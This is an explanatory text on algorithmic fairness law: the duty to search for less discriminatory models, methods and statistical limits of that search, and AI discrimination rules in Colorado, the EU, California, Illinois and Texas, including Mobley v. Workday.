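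Courts and agencies have long disagreed about who has to look for a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) traces the dispute. Soon after the Griggs decision, a federal appeals court held in Robinson v. Lorillard that an employer could prove business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would do the job with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court assigned the third step, showing that such an alternative exists, to the plaintiff, without overruling Lorillard. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 called for employers that validate a test to make a reasonable search for alternatives. The Supreme Court made the third step harder for plaintiffs on June 5, 1989, and in 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it had stood the day before, though that law had been unclear too. In 2013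 the housing department assigned the burden to plaintiffs, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative.

The standard for an acceptable alternative is just as unsettled. Some courts require it to be equally effective, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has accepted a comparably effective one and the housing department rejected the "equally effective" wording. Courts have refused to excuse a discriminatory practice merely because it saves a firm some administrative expense, but they can reject an alternative that costs too much, especially if its benefit is uncertain.

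### Who should do the searching

Black and colleagues argue that firms should have a legal duty to search for a less discriminatory model before they use one with disparate effects, because a firm can hardly call its model necessary if reasonable effort would have found an equally good and fairer one. They also note that rejected applicants lack the data, skills and computing power to train rival models, while developers already compare many candidates for accuracy and could measure disparity at the same time. Under the proposal, a firm would have to show at the second step of a disparate impact case that it had made a reasonable search, and the plaintiff could still produce a better model at the third. No court had addressed such a duty when they wrote. Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate impact, though the doctrine remains in the text of Title VII.

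Skeptics reply that the search could go on forever, because the next model might always be fairer. Black and colleagues ask only for a reasonable search, in which a firm collects or infers people's demographic groups, measures disparities before and after deployment, looks for alternative models and records why it stopped, and uses a set method to decide when to adopt one. Black and colleagues would expect the firm to spend more where the disparity is larger, and would require it to make any investment that pays for itself, such as new data that also makes the model more accurate.

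Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's input features and adjusted the training settings. It counted a candidate as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's measure, and found several fairer models that qualified. Upstart declined to adopt this approach, saying that the monitor's alternative would reduce accuracy too much. The work had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model in the meantime.

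Black and colleagues take the case as evidence that an outsider is badly placed to conduct the search. It also shows the limit of their proposal, because even a cooperative company and a competent monitor could not agree on how much worse a model may perform and still count as equivalent.

### The search as a procedure

A developer can carry out the search as follows:

1. Choose a measure of performance and a tolerance, meaning the largest loss that still leaves a model fit for its purpose.
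2. Train many candidates with different features, model types, settings and random seeds, and drop those outside the tolerance.
3. Measure each candidate's disparity on data that it did not see in training.
4. Pick the candidate with the smallest disparity.
5. Confirm the result on new data that played no part in the choice.
6. Document the candidates, the reasons for rejecting them and the reason for stopping.

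A few lenders already train thousands of candidates and accept a performance loss of 1% to 2%, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026).

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 400 in group a and 300 in group b are qualified. The employer sets a tolerance of one percentage point of accuracy.

| | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group a | 400 (40%) | 390 (39%) |
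| Selected from group b | 240 (24%) | 300 (30%) |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Qualified people selected | 490 of 700 | 511 of 700 |
| Unqualified people selected | 150 of 1,300 | 179 of 1,300 |
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.6% |

The alternative makes 368 mistakes instead of 360, which is within the tolerance, and selects 60 more people from group b. Its ratio is still below four fifths, so the employer may have to justify the remaining gap. But a plaintiff at the third step needs only an alternative with a smaller disparity, so an employer that kept the baseline would have to defend that choice on the grounds that it makes eight fewer mistakes in 2,000 decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends that a vendor that screens for many jobs compute the ratio for each job separately, because a pooled ratio can look acceptable while the ratios for some jobs are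 below four fifths.

#### Setting the tolerance

The right measure of performance depends on the business. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, cite a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default. If the firm in the example were a lender, the baseline would approve 490 borrowers who repay and 150 who default, leaving it 40 good accounts ahead. The alternative would approve 511 who repay and 179 who default, leaving it 26 good accounts short. A tolerance based on accuracy would therefore allow a model that turns the lender's profit into a loss.

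Black and colleagues accept that firms may need stricter measures than accuracy, and expect fairer models to exist under those too, though fewer of them. They worry more about firms that reject every alternative by citing a vague effect on revenue, or by tolerating so little loss in performance that nothing passes. They would make the firm justify both the measure and the tolerance. Dai and colleagues advise choosing the largest loss the business can accept, because the number of eligible models grows quickly with the tolerance. On large datasets, the firm should expect to lose about that much accuracy, because the average eligible model loses about as much as the tolerance allows.

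#### Checking the winner and knowing when to stop

The fifth step is needed because the smallest of many measured gaps is partly due to luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 16 points, and the developer measures each on a different sample of 1,000 people per group. Chance typically moves each measurement by about two points, so the smallest of the 100 will probably be near 11.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for ending the search. Let U be the smallest disparity found so far. The firm may stop when

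(chance that the next model beats U) × (average improvement if it does) ≤ γ

where γ is the cost of training one more model divided by the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. The firm knows neither factor on the left, but it can put an upper limit on each. The improvement cannot exceed U, because the disparity cannot fall below zero. The chance of beating U after t models (for t above 1) is at most

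1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

and the probability that this limit ever fails during the search is no more than α. In the example, the best gap is 9 points. With α = 5%, the chance that the next model improves on it is at most 11.3% after 60 models, so the expected gain is at most about one point. After 1,000 models the expected gain is at most 0.09 points.

In tests on public credit, employment and housing data, the actual gains shrank faster. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. A firm can give a court the calculation as evidence that further retraining would achieve little.

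That evidence covers only the training procedure the firm chose to repeat. A developer can satisfy the rule by changing only the random seed, without trying a different feature. Hays and colleagues present their method as one part of a longer search, and suggest that a firm move on to other parts of development once retraining stops helping. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing different types of model early on, which adds little work to tuning any one of them.

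### Mathematical limits

A firm accused of neglecting to search for a less discriminatory model might answer that none exists, or that finding one is too hard. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examined both defenses.

They measure a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of selecting the wrong people. In the example with λ = 1, a perfect model has a utility of 1 but selects 400 people from group a and 300 from group b. The cheapest way to close the gap is to select 100 unqualified people from group b as well, which costs 100/1,300 and leaves a utility of 0.923. (Turning away 100 qualified people from group a would cost 100/700.) In general, with group 1 having the higher base rate,

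U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. Laufer and colleagues prove that if the firm may decide some cases at random and its model scores U* or less, there is a model with no disparity and at least the same utility. The employer's baseline scores 490/700 − 150/1,300 = 0.585, far below U*.

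The theorem refutes the argument that different base rates make a trade-off inevitable, except for models that are already nearly perfect. It does not give the firm a usable model, because the proof sorts people by their true outcomes, which nobody knows when the decision is made.

The second defense is partly right. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fairer rule of equal utility exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a program that knows the true probabilities can efficiently get as close as desired to the least discriminatory rule. If a court counts only significant improvements, a firm that gets close faces little risk from a plaintiff with a slightly fairer model.

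Laufer and colleagues also find that a plaintiff with enough freedom can nearly always build a model that beats the firm's on the available data. One such rule selects everyone with a good outcome in the firm's old records and every applicant since the firm's model went into use. It is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, but it would be useless on anyone else. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably project to be at least as accurate as the firm's model, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court has to judge whether the projection is reasonable, for instance by asking whether the plaintiff's model is much more complex than the firm's.

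Another difficulty arises when two models looked identical during development, the firm picked one, and data from later applicants showed that the other was fairer. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court deciding whether the firm did wrong should use only the data the firm had at the time, but a court deciding what the firm should do from now on has reason to use all the data. They leave open how one legal test can serve both purposes.

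### Proving that no fairer model exists

An ordinary search can find an alternative but cannot prove that none exists. Gillis and colleagues developed a method that can do both for linear models, which give each feature a weight and approve an applicant if the weighted sum reaches a threshold. Among all such models, it looks for the one that minimizes the disparity, provided that

false negative rate ≤ baseline's false negative rate + slack

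false positive rate ≤ baseline's false positive rate + slack

The auditor sets the slack, often at zero. The program has a variable for each past applicant that equals 1 if the model misclassifies that person, so it counts errors exactly. Most fair training methods use a smooth approximation of this count, which can miss a less discriminatory model. The program tracks the best model found so far and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model that meets the limits. If the baseline has a disparity of 10 points and the lower bound is 9.8, the lender has evidence that no linear model within those limits would reduce the disparity much on these data.

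Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of baseline model and three sets of economic conditions. They found a fairer model in every audit, and in 15 of them the disparity was also smaller on new data. In one audit, the baseline refused good borrowers with thin credit files 13.9 percentage points more often than other good borrowers. The alternative cut that gap to 3.3 points, and on new data from 10.2 points to 2.3.

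The limits on errors held up much less well on the new data, where the alternative's false positive rate was higher than the baseline's in 15 of the 18 audits. In one audit, on a German credit dataset with only 200 borrowers in the test set, the alternative approved 62.3% of those who would default, compared with 34.4% for the baseline. A lender would have good reason to refuse that model. Gillis and colleagues treat a discovered alternative as a sign that the lender should revisit its development process, and caution that a failed search doesn't rule out an alternative that uses other types of model or other features.

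### Does a fairer model almost always exist?

Black and colleagues write that an equally accurate and less discriminatory algorithm "almost always exists". Laufer and colleagues' theorem supports this claim if it covers every possible way of sorting a group of people. Dai and colleagues count all 2^N ways of accepting or rejecting N people as models, but they note that training may be unable to produce some of them.

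Evidence about models that developers can train is more mixed. Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models for each setup, repeatedly drew samples of up to 100, picked the model with the smallest disparity from each sample and tested it on new data. The table compares the selected model with the average candidate when the samples contained resampled versions of each model. The Adult data concern income.

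| Data and model | Change in selection gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011, not significant |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Adult, random forest | −1.0 points | +0.012 |
| German Credit, all three | No significant change | No significant change |

Searching reduced the gap for every model on the Adult data, by one point to more than four, but logistic regression lost some utility. On the German data, where the sample and the initial gap were small, the search produced no reliable improvement.

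Black and colleagues say that large reductions are not guaranteed. An accurate model has few errors to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help, and a search costs money. The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, that if a model makes many errors and has a large gap, a modest search will often find one with a somewhat smaller gap. That improvement may not be big enough to matter in law. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that regulators have to judge this from finite data, and describes a statistical test for whether an alternative exists that is at least as accurate for each group.

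A search can also overlook the best candidate. On the Adult data, the random forest that looked fairest out of 100 was also the fairest on new data in only 37% of trials. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing firms for rejecting a model that later proves fairer. Black and colleagues would allow a plaintiff to cite a rejected model as evidence that the firm knew of an alternative. A court could address both concerns by asking what the firm's own measurements showed when it chose its model.

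Biased records undermine this procedure. In the earlier example with 60 mislabeled applicants, the correct rule scores five points lower on the records than the ordinarily trained model, so a tolerance of one or two points would exclude it. Black and colleagues insist that a reasonable search should not excuse a model built on fundamentally flawed data, such as a tenant screening model based on eviction and criminal records.

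### Using protected attributes in training

To compare disparities, a developer needs to know which group each person in its data belongs to. The finished model can then score new applicants without that information. Lawyers disagree about whether using group data during development in this way amounts to disparate treatment.

The argument that choosing the less discriminatory model is itself discrimination starts from the firm's motive. In the example, the employer picks the alternative because it selects more people from group b, and at least ten people from group a are rejected whom the baseline would have selected. They could argue that they were rejected because of their race. Nachbar (2021) maintains in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* that the law regulates how a firm makes decisions rather than how evenly the results are distributed, and calls changing a process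 to balance its outcomes "extremely problematic". Critics of the search can also cite Ricci v. DeStefano, in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam that would have led to almost all the promotions going to white firefighters. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was disparate treatment of those who had done well. In 2023 the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

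Black and colleagues answer that the model applies the same rule to everyone, and no applicant's own race affects the decision about them. They read Ricci as protecting firefighters who had already taken the exam, many after considerable study, and note that the Court allowed employers to consider fairness to all races while designing a test. Choosing a model before using it resembles designing a test. The 2023 ruling concerned policies under which race could decide an individual's admission, and it applied the Constitution, which does not directly bind private firms. They add that because no single model is correct, nobody can legitimately expect a firm to use a particular one.

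The last argument is strongest when the models are equally accurate. If the firm gives up measurable accuracy, a rejected applicant can say that it passed over a better model for racial reasons. Tolerating a larger loss of accuracy therefore makes the search more useful but harder to defend.

The legal risk of a search also depends on how it uses group data. A developer can train every candidate without group data and use that data only to compare the results, as Laufer and colleagues did in their experiments. Black and colleagues consider many such techniques clearly lawful, but they concede that training a model to equalize selection rates, as a demographic parity constraint does, may raise legal concerns. Gillis and colleagues' method also uses each past applicant's group while it sets the weights. Separate thresholds go furthest, because they use the new applicant's own group. The legally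 safest search is therefore limited to the models that ordinary training happens to produce, and methods that aim directly at a smaller gap carry more risk.

Nachbar proposes to treat replacing a model as two decisions, rejecting the old one and adopting the new one. The law applies different requirements to each, which he thinks leaves firms considerable room to reduce disparities. His approach fits a firm that drops a model because of its results and then builds a new one for ordinary business reasons. It fits less easily when a firm picks the replacement from a hundred candidates because it has the smallest racial gap.

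## From voluntary promises to legal duties

Disparate impact law usually applies to a model only after it has rejected people and someone has complained. From 2018 onward, companies and then legislatures added steps for developers to take beforehand, such as testing a model, documenting its limits and reporting problems to an official. Colorado's 2024 law imposed the strictest version of these duties, but the state replaced it two years later with a narrower law.

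### Principles, model cards and internal audits

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a US military drone program. One of the seven principles was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". Google promised to try to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly those related to characteristics such as race, gender, income and political belief, and admitted that fair and unfair biases are not always easy to tell apart. In February 2025 it replaced the seven principles with three broad commitments. The one on responsible development mentions testing and safeguards to prevent harmful outcomes and "avoid unfair bias", but lists no characteristics.

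Google's fairness principle is so general that outsiders have little to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would have to show that a particular model was unfair in the sense Google meant, and Google specified no test for unfairness and no maximum gap between groups.

Researchers at Google and elsewhere proposed more specific practices. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors introduced the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses and its data, and reports error rates for separate groups and for combinations of them, such as older women. One of their sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's errors were concentrated among older men, whom it often labeled as smiling when they were not. A single accuracy figure would have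 hidden this. But the firm that writes a card chooses which groups and errors to report. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish descend from the model card and share this weakness.

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors, several of them also behind the model card, described how a firm could audit a system before release. Their procedure has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors compare the planned use with the firm's own principles and list the ways it could harm people.
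2. **Mapping:** they identify who builds the system and who is affected by it, and interview the staff.
3. **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including model cards and descriptions of the datasets.
4. **Testing:** they run the system on difficult cases, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the developers and record the decision, which may be to abandon the product.

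Internal auditors can see code and training data that a firm would never show outsiders, and they can act before anyone is harmed. But they work for the firm they audit and, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, may share its biases. Nothing obliges the firm to follow their advice or publish their findings, although Colorado tried to impose such an obligation.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and health care. Under the law, algorithmic discrimination meant that using an AI system unlawfully put people at a disadvantage because of a protected attribute, through either unequal treatment or unequal effects. This definition covered both disparate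 treatment and disparate impact. It excluded a firm's tests of its own system for bias and the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The central duty was reasonable care, a standard familiar from negligence law. Developers had to use it to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in the uses they intended and contracted for, and deployers had a similar duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, which in 2025 postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, restates most of the mechanism. For a vendor that sells a résumé screener to an employer, it would have worked like this:

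1. The vendor gives the employer documents on the system's data, limitations and tests for discrimination. The law named model cards as one suitable format.
2. The employer sets up a risk management program and completes an impact assessment, which analyzes the risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. It repeats the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification.
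3. The employer tells applicants about the system. Those it rejects receive the reasons and a chance to correct their data and appeal.
4. The employer checks every year that the system is not causing discrimination. If it discovers any, it notifies the attorney general within 90 days.
5. If the vendor learns of such a risk, from its own tests or a credible report by a customer, it notifies the attorney general and all known customers within 90 days.

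A firm that did all this was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. The firm did not have to guarantee equal results.

The reporting duty had a weakness, because the definition covered only *unlawful* differences. If an employer's annual review found that the screener selected 40% of one group and 24% of another, the employer might conclude that the gap reflected real differences in qualifications, and it would then have nothing to report. The attorney general could demand the impact assessment and disagree, but an applicant could not get it through the state's open-records act, because the law exempted documents submitted to the attorney general. Reporters had used that kind of act to obtain the COMPAS scores.

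### What Colorado removed

The 2024 law never took practical effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, after the AI company xAI challenged it. Attorney General Phil Weiser said that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law does not repeal the old provisions until January 1, 2027, so the duty of care formally reached its start date of June 30, 2026, with no official enforcing it.

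| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Uses, data, foreseeable limitations, and how the developer tested for discrimination | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Risk program and impact assessment | Required of deployers | None |
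| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction and appeal | Correction, and human review if technically feasible | Correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Three years | Three years |

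*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and reports as important safety requirements that the state removed. The law firm Davis Polk counts several of these among the old law's most controversial elements.

The narrower wording on risk matters as much as the missing duties. The 2024 law required developers to deal with known or reasonably foreseeable risks, while the 2026 law requires them to disclose only known limitations and risks. This gives developers a reason not to compare selection rates between groups, because they must tell customers about any gap they find but can truthfully disclose none if they never checked. Customers can offset this by demanding test results before they buy, and lawsuits under other statutes may also encourage testing.

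The definition of automated decision-making technology is broad. It includes any technology that uses computation on personal data to produce scores, rankings or other output that helps someone decide about an individual. The law applies if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. But there are many exemptions:

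- Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms meet the act's requirements in their insurance business.
- The documentation, notice and review rules do not apply to most health care providers and health insurers, or to firms that handle data for them, except in employment decisions. The cost-based algorithm for choosing patients would probably escape these rules.
- Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law already requires, if those notices also contain what Colorado asks for.
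- A general chatbot falls outside the definition if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits them.

The last exemption matters for developers of large language models. An employer that pastes résumés into a general chatbot may be using a covered system, but the chatbot's developer does not have to give the employer any documents unless it marketed, configured or licensed the model for that purpose.

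### What rejected applicants can still do

From January 2027, an employer, lender or other deployer in Colorado must tell people that it uses the technology. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. Adverse outcomes include worse terms, such as a higher price, if they are likely to put an opportunity substantially out of reach. The person can then ask to correct factual errors in their data, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

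The person can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to overturn the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, and that information has to come from the developer.

These rights suit individual errors, such as a credit file that lists someone else's debt, but they work poorly against discrimination, because disparate impact is visible only across many decisions. An applicant from the group with a 24% selection rate can prove that the system misread the dates of a previous job, but neither the applicant nor a reviewer who looks at one file at a time can see that the other group's rate is 40%.

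### Dividing the fault

The 2026 law leaves existing statutes, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, to govern discrimination, and requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. A developer is liable only to the extent that its system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. If an employer buys software for scheduling interviews and uses the response times it records to reject applicants who reply slowly, the developer is not liable under these rules.

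Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the vendor 30%. The vendor cannot use an indemnity clause, by which the customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses, to pass its $30,000 share to the employer. The act voids any indemnity clause that protects a firm from damages for its own discriminatory acts, so the employer cannot pass its $70,000 to the vendor either. Both may still buy insurance, and a vendor that met its documentation duties may keep a clause that protects it from a customer's unintended uses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to immediately review their contracts with AI vendors.

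This gives developers a financial reason to test their systems, even though the act doesn't require it. The strength of that reason depends on who can sue them. Under the act, a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination case, but the act creates no new private right of action. Courts may have to decide whether a rejected applicant can sue a vendor that is neither an employer nor an employment agency.

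Only the attorney general can enforce the rules on documents, notices, records and review. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the firm 60 days to fix it, unless the firm acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. Each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 under Colorado's consumer protection law. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need four tenths of one extra employee.

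### The draft rules

The act required the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, his office filed a first draft on August 11, 2026. It published an interim draft on October 6, and the rules were still in draft at the public hearing on October 26.

The August text, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), specifies what developers must provide. A developer must state which types of decision its system is unsuitable for. If it withholds information, it must cite its legal authority, and it cannot use trade secrets as a reason to provide nothing. The draft also covers the "midstream developer", a firm that builds its product on someone else's system. For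 example, a company that sells a decision tool based on a third party's language model must collect the available documents from that third party and pass them on to its customers.

The draft requires more than the act's own list when someone receives an adverse decision. The deployer has to give the principal reasons, and citing "internal standards" is not enough. If a score was one of the reasons, the notice has to state it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a tenant double the usual security deposit because of a predicted risk of property damage of 82 out of 100. The notice has to give that number and say that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score. Under such a rule, a deployer would be in violation if its language model gave "Other" as a reason for denial, as one model did in the mortgage audit.

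Business groups objected to much of this. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects mainly to the October draft's presumption that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and reached an outcome consistent with it. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool.

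He is partly right. If a tool recommends rejecting 60% of applicants, and a reviewer who glances at the output but ignores it also rejects 60%, the two will agree by chance in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. The presumption would then apply to about half of the decisions even though the tool influenced none of them. But the employer can rebut it by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Only the employer has records of how its reviewers decide, so an applicant who had to prove influence would usually fail. The stronger objection to the presumption is that it burdens the employer with keeping those records.

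Crenshaw also objects to a rule requiring that people who ask for their data receive their final score or rank, because competitors and fraudsters could use scores to work out how a model operates. Outsiders also need scores to look for gaps between groups. If enough rejected applicants shared theirs, researchers could make comparisons much as ProPublica did. A sample of volunteers would be less reliable than the complete county records ProPublica used, but the act provides no other way for the public to examine a private system's results.

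Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups also objected to the starting date at the hearing. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Attorney General Weiser kept the January 1 date and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. That statement does not bind him or the successor who takes over when his term ends in January 2027.

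### The European Union's data duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts earlier in a system's life, with the training data. Article 10 sets rules for the data that providers (the EU's term for developers) use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits and policing.

- **Article 10(2)(f)** requires providers to examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a lender trains next year's model on this year's decisions.
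- **Article 10(2)(g)** requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify.

Article 10 sets no fairness test and no maximum gap between groups. A provider could comply by reweighting its data, adding a fairness constraint or collecting new data, if the method suits the bias it found. Article 10(2) also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The error in the health care algorithm lay in such an assumption, that medical cost measures medical need. A developer that had to write this down might have noticed the problem before patients did, though it could also have written it down without questioning it.

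To check whether data are biased against an ethnic group, a provider has to know who belongs to it. European data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other matters without a special justification. (Sex and age are not on that list.) The original act contained an exception in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems. Amendments adopted in 2026 put the exception in a new Article 4a and extend it to other developers and to deployers. The conditions are strict:

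- The firm cannot find and correct the bias effectively with other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records.
- It limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and documents who has access.
- It does not pass them to anyone else.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period.
- It records why it needed them.

The ban on sharing makes outside checks harder. A provider that hires an auditor may have to let the auditor work on the provider's premises and systems, or hand over only the totals. The exception also permits providers to use sensitive data, but they still have to obtain it. A firm that never asked applicants about their ethnicity would have to start asking, and some applicants would refuse to answer.

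The same amendments postponed the duties in Article 10. For most of the listed uses, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028. A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to the higher of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but for smaller firms the limit is the lower of the two. Most providers of the listed systems will assess their own compliance, and national authorities can inspect the documents later.

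The EU act also requires reports similar to those Colorado abandoned. Providers must tell the national authority about serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days of learning of them. As in Colorado's 2024 law, the duty depends on the firm recognizing that it has found a breach.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American developer can also face a discrimination claim that doesn't rely on an AI statute. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a large provider of personnel systems. He says all of them rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

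Workday replied that it is not Mobley's employer and that its customers make the hiring decisions. But federal employment law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on that basis. She reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others, so its software did more than apply the employers' criteria. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his argument that Workday is an employment agency.

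In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its tools did not recommend. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the group could be very large.

None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate. The collective action was provisional, because Workday could ask the court to break up the group after both sides had exchanged evidence. The legal basis is also not secure everywhere, because two federal appeals courts, neither of which covers California, have held that the age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims.

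Under the agent theory, a developer that screens applicants for thousands of employers could nevertheless be held liable for the combined effect of its tools, which no single employer can see. The theory would not cover a firm that only supplies a component, such as a general language model that someone else turns into a screening product.

### California, Illinois and Texas

California has two sets of rules. Under civil rights regulations in force since October 1, 2025, employers and the agents that recruit or screen applicants for them can be liable for discrimination through an automated system. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations do not require testing for bias, but whether an employer tested, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what it did about the results can count for or against it in court. An employer that tested and responded to the results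 is in a stronger position than one that never tested. This gives employers a reason to test, whereas Colorado's duty to disclose known risks gives them a reason not to.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's act both apply from January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules cover only businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement. Colorado's act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, and also covers tools that only assist a human decision-maker. If a recruiter understands a system's scores, weighs them with other information and can overrule them, California's rules don't apply to the employer, but Colorado's act probably does.

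Where the California rules do apply, they give people more protection. A business must let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Systems that only assess someone's ability to perform are exempt from this requirement if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the exemption therefore needs some evidence that its system does not discriminate, so the exemption is the closest these privacy rules come to a testing requirement.

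Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees or applicants on a protected ground, or using zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI. The ban on discriminatory effects does not require proof of intent. By contrast, a Texas law that took effect on the same day prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so a developer that unknowingly sells a biased model does not violate it. Under the Texas law, disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

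### Who owes what

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What they owe | To whom | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company AI principles | The firm that published them | What the firm promised | The public | Since 2018 at Google | None, unless an authority proves deception |
| Federal employment law | Employers and, under the theory in *Mobley*, vendors that act as their agents | Not to discriminate | Applicants and employees | In force | Back pay and court orders; damages for some intentional violations |
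| Colorado, 2024 law | Developers and deployers | Reasonable care, documents, assessments and reports | Consumers and the attorney general | June 30, 2026 on paper; repealed from January 1, 2027 | Up to $20,000 per violation, never enforced |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Developers | Documents on uses, data and known limitations; notice of updates | Deployers | January 1, 2027 | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after 60 days to cure |
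| Colorado, 2026 law | Deployers | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Affected people | January 1, 2027 | Same as for developers |
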